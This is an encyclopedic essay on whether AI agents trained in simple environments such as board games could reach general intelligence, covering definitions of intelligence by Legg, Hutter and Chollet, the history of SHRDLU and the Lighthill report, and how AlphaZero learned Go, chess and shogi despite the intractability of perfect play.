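# Can AI trained in simple environments reach general intelligence, and would the computation be intractable?

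## Simple worlds, general intelligence and intractable computation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one task such as playing chess or predicting the weather. One long-standing proposal is to build it by putting a learning program in an artificial world, usually a game or a simulation, and letting it improve by trial and error. Games are suitable because a computer can play millions of them, score each result exactly and start again after every failure. Programs that learned largely this way have beaten the best human players of Go and of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Researchers disagree about whether the method could produce general intelligence, and about whether any computer could do the computation required.

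The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, neural networks that first learn to predict human text (pretraining) and then practise on particular tasks. A program trained only in an artificial world gets none of the knowledge in that text, so the success of one kind of system is weak evidence about the other.

### A learner in a small world

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show every part of such a set-up. The agent is the program that places the crosses. Its environment is everything it interacts with: the nine squares, the rule that three in a row wins, and the opponent, whose moves the agent sees only as new noughts on the board. On each turn, the agent observes the board and takes an action by placing a cross in an empty square. When the game ends, the environment returns a reward, say 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its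 move for each board.

Reinforcement learning begins with a policy that moves more or less at random. After each game, the training procedure makes the agent's moves a little more likely in the same positions if it won, and less likely if it lost. With enough games, the agent blocks every threat and stops losing. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so the whole policy fits in a table with one line for each. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter say that tic-tac-toe needs five steps of foresight, which is too few for chess.

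If the board is enlarged to four by four, the table has no entries for the new positions, and the agent must start again. If instead the rule is reversed so that three in a row loses, the table still covers every position, but many of its moves are now blunders. A child who had learned the ordinary game would do better, because the idea of a threat and the habit of asking what the opponent will do next both carry over. This is called transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on another. Legg and Hutter draw the same contrast from chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until engineers reworked it.

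In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, the AI researcher said that a system can get by on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that a wide range of environments, very long tasks or scarce data require one that can get "more out of less".

### Three claims

Some researchers hold that an agent trained in a simple world with fixed rules can learn only what that world contains. Once the tic-tac-toe agent never loses, its reward gives it no incentive to learn anything else. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that the complexity of a trained agent normally tracks the complexity of its environment, which suggests that a highly capable agent needs a complex one. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a founder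 of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed discuss a stronger version, the "big world hypothesis". They argue that the real world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep learning for as long as it acts.

Bansal and colleagues disputed the idea that a simple environment limits what an agent can learn. They set simulated bodies against one another in a three-dimensional world with simple rules, and trained them by self-play, in which the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the agent. The bodies learned to tackle, duck, block and feint. None of these skills was written into the rules, and the pressure to learn them came from facing opponents who were always about equally good. This result supports the rival claim that richer worlds and better learning algorithms can remove the limit. *Neural MMO* (2019), which describes a simulated world modelled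 on online games with very many players, qualifies this by arguing that competition magnifies the curriculum an environment offers but cannot replace it, much as jungles produce more species than deserts. The paper leaves open how simple the starting world could be.

The best-known supporter of this second view today is David Silver, who was central to DeepMind's game-playing systems. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* (January 2026), Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge, and he wants agents that learn from their own experience. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised a seed round of 1.1 billion dollars, the largest ever in Europe, as Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The funding reflects investors' confidence but doesn't settle whether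 the claim is true. The two camps also overlap, since Sutton, who doubts that a simulator can match the world, wrote a 2025 paper with Silver calling for this shift from human data to experience.

A third group can grant that some clever algorithm in some rich world would produce general intelligence in principle. They claim that it would need more computation than could ever be available. If they are right, the other disagreements hardly matter.

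### What "complex" means

The word "complex" has at least three meanings in this dispute. It can mean that a world's rules are long, that the behaviour within it is intricate, or that some question about it is hard to compute. A world can be complex in one of these senses but not in another.

Consider a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd, repeating until the result is 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18. Starting from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is short and each step is easy arithmetic, but the path is so intricate that hardly anyone would guess it from the rule.

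The standard measure of the length of rules is description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A trillion zeros in a row have a very low complexity, since a short loop prints them, while a long string of coin tosses almost always has a high one. A world with long rules can still be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment where actions and observations are related in such complex ways that describing it takes a long program, but the agent always gets the maximum reward whatever it does.

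If complexity means description length, it is nearly a theorem that simple worlds limit the complexity of the agents trained in them. A program that contains the world's rules, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training can reproduce the trained agent by rerunning the training. If all of those are short, the agent has a short description too. But this limit restricts agents little, because an object with a short description can behave in very intricate ways, and finding it may take an enormous amount of computation, which description length does not measure. The remaining question is whether the behaviour that arises in a simple world is useful anywhere else.

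A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but only with time or memory that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. With the second method, a computer a thousand times faster could solve a problem of only size 110 in the same time. The usual example of an intractable problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, where 20 cities already allow about 60 quadrillion tours.

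That problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" quickly, meaning in polynomial time. For example, it can quickly check that a given tour is shorter than a given length. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that none exists. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of a problem, and the instances that people care about may be much easier. In 2006 a program called Concorde found the shortest tour through 85,900 points in a chip design and proved that no shorter one exists.

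### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version covers every environment that a computer could simulate.

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, identified with its policy, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, and K(μ) is the description complexity of that environment. The sum Υ is the agent's universal intelligence. Each environment is weighted by 2 to the power −K(μ), so one extra bit in its shortest program halves its weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward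 agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

An agent that has mastered one world and can do nothing else earns one term of this sum, plus whatever it scores elsewhere by luck. Deep Blue therefore scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has earned and usually repeats the best one, because that program keeps learning in new environments and picks up at least some regularity in almost all of them. An agent trained in a single world can therefore still score well on this measure, provided that the training produced a way of learning and not just a finished policy. The measure gives simple worlds most of the weight, so a high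 score guarantees competence in them but is much weaker evidence of competence in a world as complex as the human one. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter suggest that testers who want to include worldly knowledge could measure each environment's complexity given a body of background text such as Wikipedia.

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a practical test from Υ. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that Υ also ignores computational resources, so two agents that would act identically get the same score even if one of them would need forever to choose a move. They propose to sample games as the test environments, count running time as part of a game's complexity,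 and limit the agent's time. They also cite a small but encouraging result in which a single agent, built to approximate Hutter's theoretical ideal, learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and some simple mazes reasonably well.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by the cost of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that high skill at any one task proves little, because a developer can buy it with built-in knowledge or with unlimited practice. Imagine a lookup table that meets each new situation with the stored answer to the most similar old one. Given a dense enough sample of situations, such a table could "solve" any video game, and its power to generalise would be no greater at the end than at the start. Chollet's schematic formula for a single task is

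$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

averaged over the possible courses of training and then over a chosen range of tasks, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Priors are the relevant information in the system before training, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a working solution that someone would still have to write after seeing the shortest program that does perfectly on the training data. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 true. The shortest rule is "true if above zero", and it fails if the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

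On this definition, mastering tic-tac-toe after endless practice scores close to zero, because the score is divided by the amount of practice and the test contains no surprises. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players well short of champion level found ways to beat it reliably. The score measures how efficiently an agent learns, rather than the policy it ends up with. The definition therefore allows an agent trained in a single world to count as intelligent, provided it can then learn unfamiliar tasks with little practice.

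*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC-AGI, the benchmark Chollet built on this idea, may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The newest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar environments and counts how many actions a system needs the first time it encounters one. Chollet's formula also omits computation, though Chollet lists it as a possible addition. Neither definition can therefore settle whether the computation is tractable, since a system might satisfy both and still be impossible to build.

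### Easy paths and hard paths

Training might never produce general intelligence, even in a world where it would be an advantage. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asks two questions about an environment: how far a generally intelligent agent would outperform a narrow one there, and how easily training could reach such an agent through small improvements. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments both favor general intelligence strongly and make it easy to reach. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of varied tasks, and that in most worlds training gets stuck at narrow skills that work well enough. We know from human evolution that at least one suitable environment exists, but not how common such environments are.

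Ngo takes hard paths seriously because of the record in games. Researchers once expected chess to require general reasoning, but the systems that mastered chess, then Go, then StarCraft were all specialists. Ngo argues that this happened because training rewards performance on the task at hand, and nobody has a principled way to reward solutions that would carry over to tasks the system has never seen. The argument depends on learning algorithms having only a weak inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, so that the environment supplies most of the content. However, the record consists mostly of single games, so it is much weaker evidence about large families of worlds.

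Gwern Branwen, who argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks gain new abilities as they absorb more data and computation, replied that environments were not holding the field back. Branwen said that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, and that agents that struggled with the standard 57 Atari games would not have done better with 526. Branwen added that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had not even finished one pass through its training text. Ngo conceded that environments were probably not the bottleneck in 2020 but restated the point as one about later decades, asking whether researchers with 10,000 times the computation and algorithms ten years ahead would know what to train on. Ngo also granted that GPT-3, which showed a good deal of generality after training only on text prediction, was evidence that the choice of environment matters less than Ngo had suggested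 in the post.

Six years later, the bottleneck has appeared, at least for language models. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them, and concluded that making good environments and tasks has become a key constraint. They argue that without varied tasks, extra computation for reinforcement learning is largely wasted. This fits Ngo's forecast and doesn't contradict what Gwern said about 2020. But it only weakly supports hard paths, because the environments are mostly code repositories and copies of office software, and the models trained in them have already learned from human text.

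### Three forms of the intractability objection

People who say that the computation would be intractable may have quite different computations in mind.

One computation that might be intractable is the search within a world. If an agent plans by trying out sequences of actions, the number of possible sequences multiplies with each further step, so a method that works in a toy world can fail in a slightly larger one. This objection applies to planning by enumeration, and a policy that has learned which few moves are worth considering may avoid it.

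Another is producing the world itself. If only a very rich environment leads to general intelligence, someone has to build or simulate it and run it for long enough; the extreme case is repeating evolution. Even modest worlds are expensive to make well. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Such an expense may be ruinous, but it is intractable in the strict sense only if it grows faster than any polynomial as the demands on the agent rise. Cheaper computers can make a large fixed cost affordable, but they can't keep up with exponential growth.

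The last concerns learning. Even if simulating the world took no computation and data were plentiful, finding a policy that fits the data could still be NP-hard. The disputed Ingenia theorem is a claim of this sort about learning to behave like a human. Faster simulators and better planning would not solve this problem. The weakness of such arguments is that they rely on the worst case. A proof that no algorithm can learn every possible pattern of behaviour does not rule out one that learns the patterns found in the actual world, if their structure suits its inductive bias.

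## The blocks world and the Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, critics of AI were arguing that success in a toy world would not carry over to the real one, and that the computation required would become intractable. The programs they criticized were written by hand. The most admired of these was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970.

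### A robot that talked about blocks

SHRDLU held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on it. A simulated robot with one hand and one eye moved the objects, and a screen showed the scene. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, gives examples of what a user could type, such as a command to pick up a block bigger than the one the robot was holding and put it in the box. The user could also ask when and why the robot had picked something up, or whether it had touched any pyramid before putting the green one on the little cube. The program also accepted new facts, such as which blocks the user liked, and asked for clarification when it could not interpret a sentence.

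To carry out the command about the bigger block, the program analysed the grammar, looked up which block the hand was holding and found a larger one. The hand could hold only one thing, so it had to put the first block down and clear away anything standing on the second. The program treated each of these tasks as a goal, often with smaller goals beneath it. It kept a record of them, so it could answer "why?" by naming the goal a move had served.

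Winograd believed that a computer could not handle language sensibly without knowing something about the subject. If city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, "they" refers to the councilmen. If "they" advocated revolution, it refers to the women, although the grammar is the same. Winograd gave SHRDLU this sort of knowledge about blocks by writing the grammar, the word meanings and the facts about the table as small programs that could call on one another. SHRDLU had no reward or training, and it learned nothing except the facts that users typed in. Its limits are therefore evidence about describing a simple world to a machine, and only indirectly about learning in one.

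### Could small worlds be joined?

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the MIT laboratory, called such simplified settings "micro-worlds". In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), they concede that a micro-world is a "fairyland", and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They defend it by comparison with engineering, where a false model can show what to study more closely. An engineer who wants to know how a structure vibrates may first assume that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. The equations then give an absurd result, infinite resistance at one frequency. The engineer recognises this as the sign of a resonance and studies that frequency with a second model, which includes damping.

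Minsky and Papert planned to build many micro-worlds and to work out how a program could use them together. In one of their examples, a children's story, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program misses the point if it takes Janet's words as true, or if it records only that she thinks the ball is bad. To understand the story, it needs a small theory of bargaining, which depends on ideas about owning, wanting and persuading. Minsky and Papert admitted that the list of such ideas seems endless at first, but they thought it was only large, because new concepts would gradually become harder to find and less necessary. They guessed that fewer than a million statements would be enough to orient a powerful intelligence in the real world, and that a program could start learning from books and experiments before the list was complete.

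They had a little evidence that programs could handle more than their original tasks. With little modification, Patrick Winston's program for learning descriptions had solved some problems from an earlier program by Thomas Evans. In *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, they proposed to extend the laboratory's language and vision work from blocks to electronics.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had taught at MIT, thought that no collection of micro-worlds would add up to everyday understanding. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert had already attacked his earlier criticisms of AI, complaining that any taxi driver held the same conclusions and that Dreyfus had added no serious reasons for them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, did give reasons for the claim about micro-worlds in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988).

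They first distinguish a universe from a world. A universe is a set of related facts, like the positions of the blocks on Winograd's table. A world, such as the world of business or the theatre, is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives meaning to what people do in it. Minsky and Papert could accept this distinction without changing their position.

The Dreyfuses then claim that these human worlds, such as business and theatre, make sense only against a background of concerns that people share. They conclude that such worlds are elaborations of everyday life, so everyday life cannot be assembled from them. Janet's offer makes this plausible, since nobody could understand it without knowing what toys and sweets are worth to children. Minsky and Papert had noticed the same dependence and responded that researchers would have to write down the background too.

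The main question is whether anyone could do so. Following the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Dreyfuses suggest that common sense may be know-how, meaning knowledge of what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years learns how they typically behave and how to respond, but may not have a theory of liquids that a programmer could copy. If so, joining micro-worlds only produces a bigger universe of facts.

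The evidence for this premise is mostly historical. Researchers tried for more than a decade to formalise common sense and made little progress. Minsky had once expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest science had ever undertaken. Winograd lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger to computer science students. This history suggests that the rules are very hard to write, but it doesn't establish that there are none.

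A neural network in training acquires roughly the know-how that comes from a vast number of cases, and the Dreyfuses recognised that such networks might succeed where hand-written rules had failed. They worried about generalisation, because any set of examples can be continued in many ways, and the examples alone don't determine which continuation a person would find reasonable. Designers can build in an inductive bias that favours the right answers on a toy problem, but the Dreyfuses doubted that this bias would adapt to other contexts. They suggested that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to generalise as people do.

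Language models have since picked up a great deal of common sense without a body, so the requirement looks too strong. However, they learned from text written by people who had bodies and needs. An agent trained only among blocks has no such text. It might become extremely good at stacking, but it would have no way to learn what a bargain is.

### The combinatorial explosion

Meanwhile, Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for an independent view of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, with comments by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and three others, as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill saw value in automation for specific purposes and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much harsher about the general-purpose research between these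 two areas, which included robots in toy worlds. He singled out the combinatorial explosion as a mathematical cause of its disappointments.

Suppose a program must find a plan of 20 steps, with 10 choices at each step. There are 10 possible plans of one step, 100 of two steps and 10²⁰ of 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. In general, *n* choices at each of *r* steps give *n*ʳ sequences.

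In Lighthill's own definition, the number of ways to combine a program's facts grows explosively as its store of facts grows. There are about 75 million ways to choose five facts from 100, and about 8 trillion ways to choose five from 1,000. If the program combines only five facts at a time, this growth is polynomial and therefore not intractable in the strict sense, though the computation may still be too large to run in practice. The growth becomes exponential if the chains of reasoning also have to get longer.

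Lighthill thought Winograd's thesis exceptionally good but found its implications discouraging. A large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. That world was so restricted that the program could resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about it. Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

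Programs of the time used heuristics, rules of thumb about which possibilities are worth examining. If a heuristic leaves two of the 10 choices at each step, the 20-step problem shrinks to about a million plans, which the computer, checking a billion plans a second, gets through in a thousandth of a second. But the number of plans still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a 60-step problem would take the same machine more than 36 years. Lighthill also complained that the heuristics came from people. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and he gave most of the credit to the humans who had devised the programs' formulas for evaluating a position.

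John McCarthy, a founder of AI research who was then at Stanford, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He said that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is a device for reducing it. Experience had also shown that chess programs usually went wrong by not examining a line of play, and less often by misjudging the position at the end of it. McCarthy therefore considered deciding where to search a scientific problem in its own right, and he objected that Lighthill's classification of AI had no place for such problems. He did not claim that anyone had solved this problem, and he admitted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

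Sutherland made a similar defence in the report itself, arguing that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go. He also conceded that nobody yet saw how to make a program create its own heuristics. That problem turned out to matter more than the size of the search. AlphaZero later learned for itself which chess moves deserve attention, although Lighthill had written that learning programs were not considered applicable to computer chess.

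Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion for limiting speech recognition programs to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and he described handwriting recognition as completely out of reach. Trained neural networks now routinely recognise handwriting and speech with large vocabularies, so these tasks were possible without trying every combination. Lighthill also reported a general view that nobody would build a broad learning system with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century, which proved correct.

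Neural networks had faced a similar objection. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest kind, with a single layer, needs impractically many components for certain tasks, such as telling whether an odd or even number of points in an image are lit. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, which include today's language models. But Minsky and Papert judged that extending the design would be "sterile", and most of the field considered the question settled. By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, only a few underfunded groups were still working on neural networks.

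Lighthill's report had a similar effect in Britain, causing a massive loss of confidence in AI among academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade. Sutherland, by contrast, had recommended five to seven years of generous support for anyone capable of real contributions, and a computer that could run American AI software, because much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982, with a meeting on knowledge-based systems that led to part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing initiative.

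### Small worlds and large worlds

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends Dreyfus's doubts from hand-written rules to algorithms of every kind. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish between a "small world" and a "large world", terms they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, every problem is well defined. A chess program works in a small world because people have defined the positions, moves and wins in advance. An animal in a forest lives in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and many situations are new. Before it can solve a problem, it must work out what the problem is and which cues matter. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization and argue that no algorithm can capture it completely.

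They argue that rules of inference apply only once a vague situation has become a definite problem. An algorithm works with symbols and operations fixed in advance, so it can solve only problems that its rules contain "explicitly or implicitly". An organism can go further because it has its own goals, whereas a machine's purposes come from outside. The organism must keep rebuilding its body to stay alive, so some things really are good or bad for it, and what is relevant depends on its goals. The argument also covers neural networks, because Jaeger and colleagues count them among the computational accounts of the mind that they reject.

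Whether the claim is true depends on how broadly we read "implicitly". When an agent learns a video game from the screen, its designers fix the grid of pixels and the set of buttons, but they needn't tell it that certain pixels form a ladder or that ladders are useful. Training can produce internal features that respond to ladders, because those features help the agent earn reward. If a problem is precoded only when a designer has laid out the options, learning systems already solve problems that are not precoded. For example, the simulated fighters of Bansal and colleagues learned feints that nobody had described to them. If "implicitly" covers everything a fixed learning procedure could produce, the claim is true of every algorithm, but we can no longer infer from it what algorithms can't do. By that standard a bacterium is limited too, since its receptors determine which chemicals it can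 detect.

Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the bacterium makes its own receptors and depends on them to survive. But this argument is about whose goals the agent pursues, and Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on where an agent's goals came from. A chess program can separate relevant moves from irrelevant ones in pursuit of a win that its designers chose for it. Jaeger and colleagues also distinguish simulating a cognitive process from claiming that the process is a computation, and they accept that algorithms can approximate some cognitive processes. They may be right that machines are not true agents, but that would not show how closely algorithms can approximate cognition.

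The contrast between small and large worlds is more useful as a warning about training environments. Lighthill praised an automatic aircraft landing system as a triumph of conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that it worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and someone guaranteed that the runway was clear. Landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and perhaps cows, would require AI. If a learning agent practised only on simulated clear runways, nothing in its training would lead it to develop a feature that responds to cows. A richer simulator could add cows, but some researchers doubt that any simulator could include everything that matters.

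## AlphaZero: learning Go, chess and shogi from the rules alone

A board game avoids the problem of the missing cows, because its rules cover everything that can happen in it. Learning in a simple, fixed world should work there if it works anywhere. The strongest result of this kind came from AlphaZero, a program introduced in 2017 by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return pieces they capture to the board as their own.

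AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by self-play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started from random play and eventually won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to predict the winner, and their input included some hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks, and its only input was the black and white stones (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaZero applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi.

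### How AlphaZero learns

The neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One, **p**, gives a probability for each possible move and serves as a first guess at the policy. The other, *v*, estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

AlphaZero does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update the average for every move on the path. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

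$$Q+k\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here *Q* is the average value of the simulations that included the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, *N* is how many times the search has visited the position, and *k* sets the amount of exploration. The second part of the score favours moves with a high *P* that the search has rarely tried.

Consider a tic-tac-toe position with crosses to move and three empty squares. The top-right square completes a row and wins, while bottom left and bottom middle lead to a draw if both sides play well. Suppose that a barely trained network gives the three squares probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that *k* is 1. The search then begins like this:

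| Simulation | Score of top right | Score of bottom left | Score of bottom middle | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | bottom left | −0.1 (network's estimate) |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.42 | bottom middle | 0 (network's estimate) |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.26 | top right | +1 (the game is over) |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | top right | +1 (the game is over) |

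AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. If the two estimates in the table stay the same, 780 simulations go to the winning square, 12 to bottom left and 8 to bottom middle. These shares, 0.975, 0.015 and 0.01, are the search probabilities **π**. With the search, AlphaZero would choose the winning square 39 times in 40, compared with one time in five using the network alone.

In self-play, the same network plays both sides, choosing moves at random in proportion to **π**. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

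$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts. If crosses win after the network estimated 0.2, this term is 0.64. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that have a high probability in the search results. In the example it is 1.59, and it would fall to 0.13 if **p** matched **π**. The last term penalises large weights, which reduces overfitting, and the constant *c* sets its strength.

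The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets for the network. No human ever supplies a correct move.

### Training and results

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a new network for each game over 700,000 steps, using 4,096 positions per step. They used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

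| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Opponent in the 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

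Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose knowledge came largely from people. Critics objected to the conditions of AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish, and the Chessprogramming wiki notes that AlphaZero may have had better hardware. DeepMind (2018) later reported a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong book of opening moves, so the original conditions can't explain the result.

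AlphaZero needed more than a rulebook. Its designers matched the network to the grid of the board and scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. More importantly, the search used the rules as a perfect simulator to compute the position that would follow any move.

MuZero, a successor that DeepMind published in 2020, replaces that simulator with a learned world model. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. A second part predicts the next list and the immediate reward for any move, and a third produces **p** and *v*. The search uses only these predictions. MuZero learned the three board games and also Atari video games, where the player isn't given the rules. But it still had to practise in the real game and be trained separately for each one.

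### Strong play in an intractable game

A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Roughly one in a hundred is legal, leaving about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. AlphaZero trained on fewer than three billion positions over 700,000 steps. After the opening, almost every position in a new game is one that did not occur in its training.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that search must become intractable as a world grows. If a Go player has 250 legal moves at each turn, enumerating every line of play just four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion positions. AlphaZero used only 800 simulations, because **p** steers the search away from most moves and *v* lets it stop long before the end of the game. In chess, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

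However, Go is provably intractable. J. M. Robson showed in the 1980s that the game is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules (Bläser and Czerner, 2026, *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*). This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Computer scientists have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, which they have not proved for NP-hard problems in general.

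Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position, which may make the game even harder because a solver has to keep track of the history. Bläser and Czerner proved that this version is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory (EXPSPACE-complete) if the problem includes a compact description of the positions already played. Its complexity without such a history is still unknown.

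These theorems describe how the work grows as the board gets larger, so they are consistent with AlphaZero's success on a board of fixed size. Perfect play on a 19 by 19 board isn't intractable in the formal sense, because a finite table could list the best move for every position. This explains little about AlphaZero's success, though, since the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

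The better explanation is that AlphaZero solves an easier problem than the one in the theorem. It only has to find good moves in the positions that arise in its games. The theorem is about a method that always determines who wins under perfect play, even in positions built to encode a hard computation. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein, who proved the corresponding theorem for chess, remarked that players would struggle to reach the positions in their proof from any reasonable starting position.

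Perfect play in Go is still far off. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that solves the five-by-five board in 16 minutes, compared with more than five hours for the previous best. The program has solved boards of up to 30 points but cannot yet solve six by six, because the proofs grow about tenfold with every two or three added points. If that rate continued, a proof for the full 19-by-19 board would be at least 10¹¹⁰ times as large as one for a 30-point board.

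Strong programs' evaluations still change, even on a 9x9 board. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines previously considered draws are stable, but the evaluations of some other variations have changed considerably.

The objection about search therefore applies to perfect play but not to strong play, which matters more here because general intelligence does not require perfection. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, since the simulator makes no errors and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaZero's success is little evidence of how much search an agent would need when it is unsure what its actions will do.

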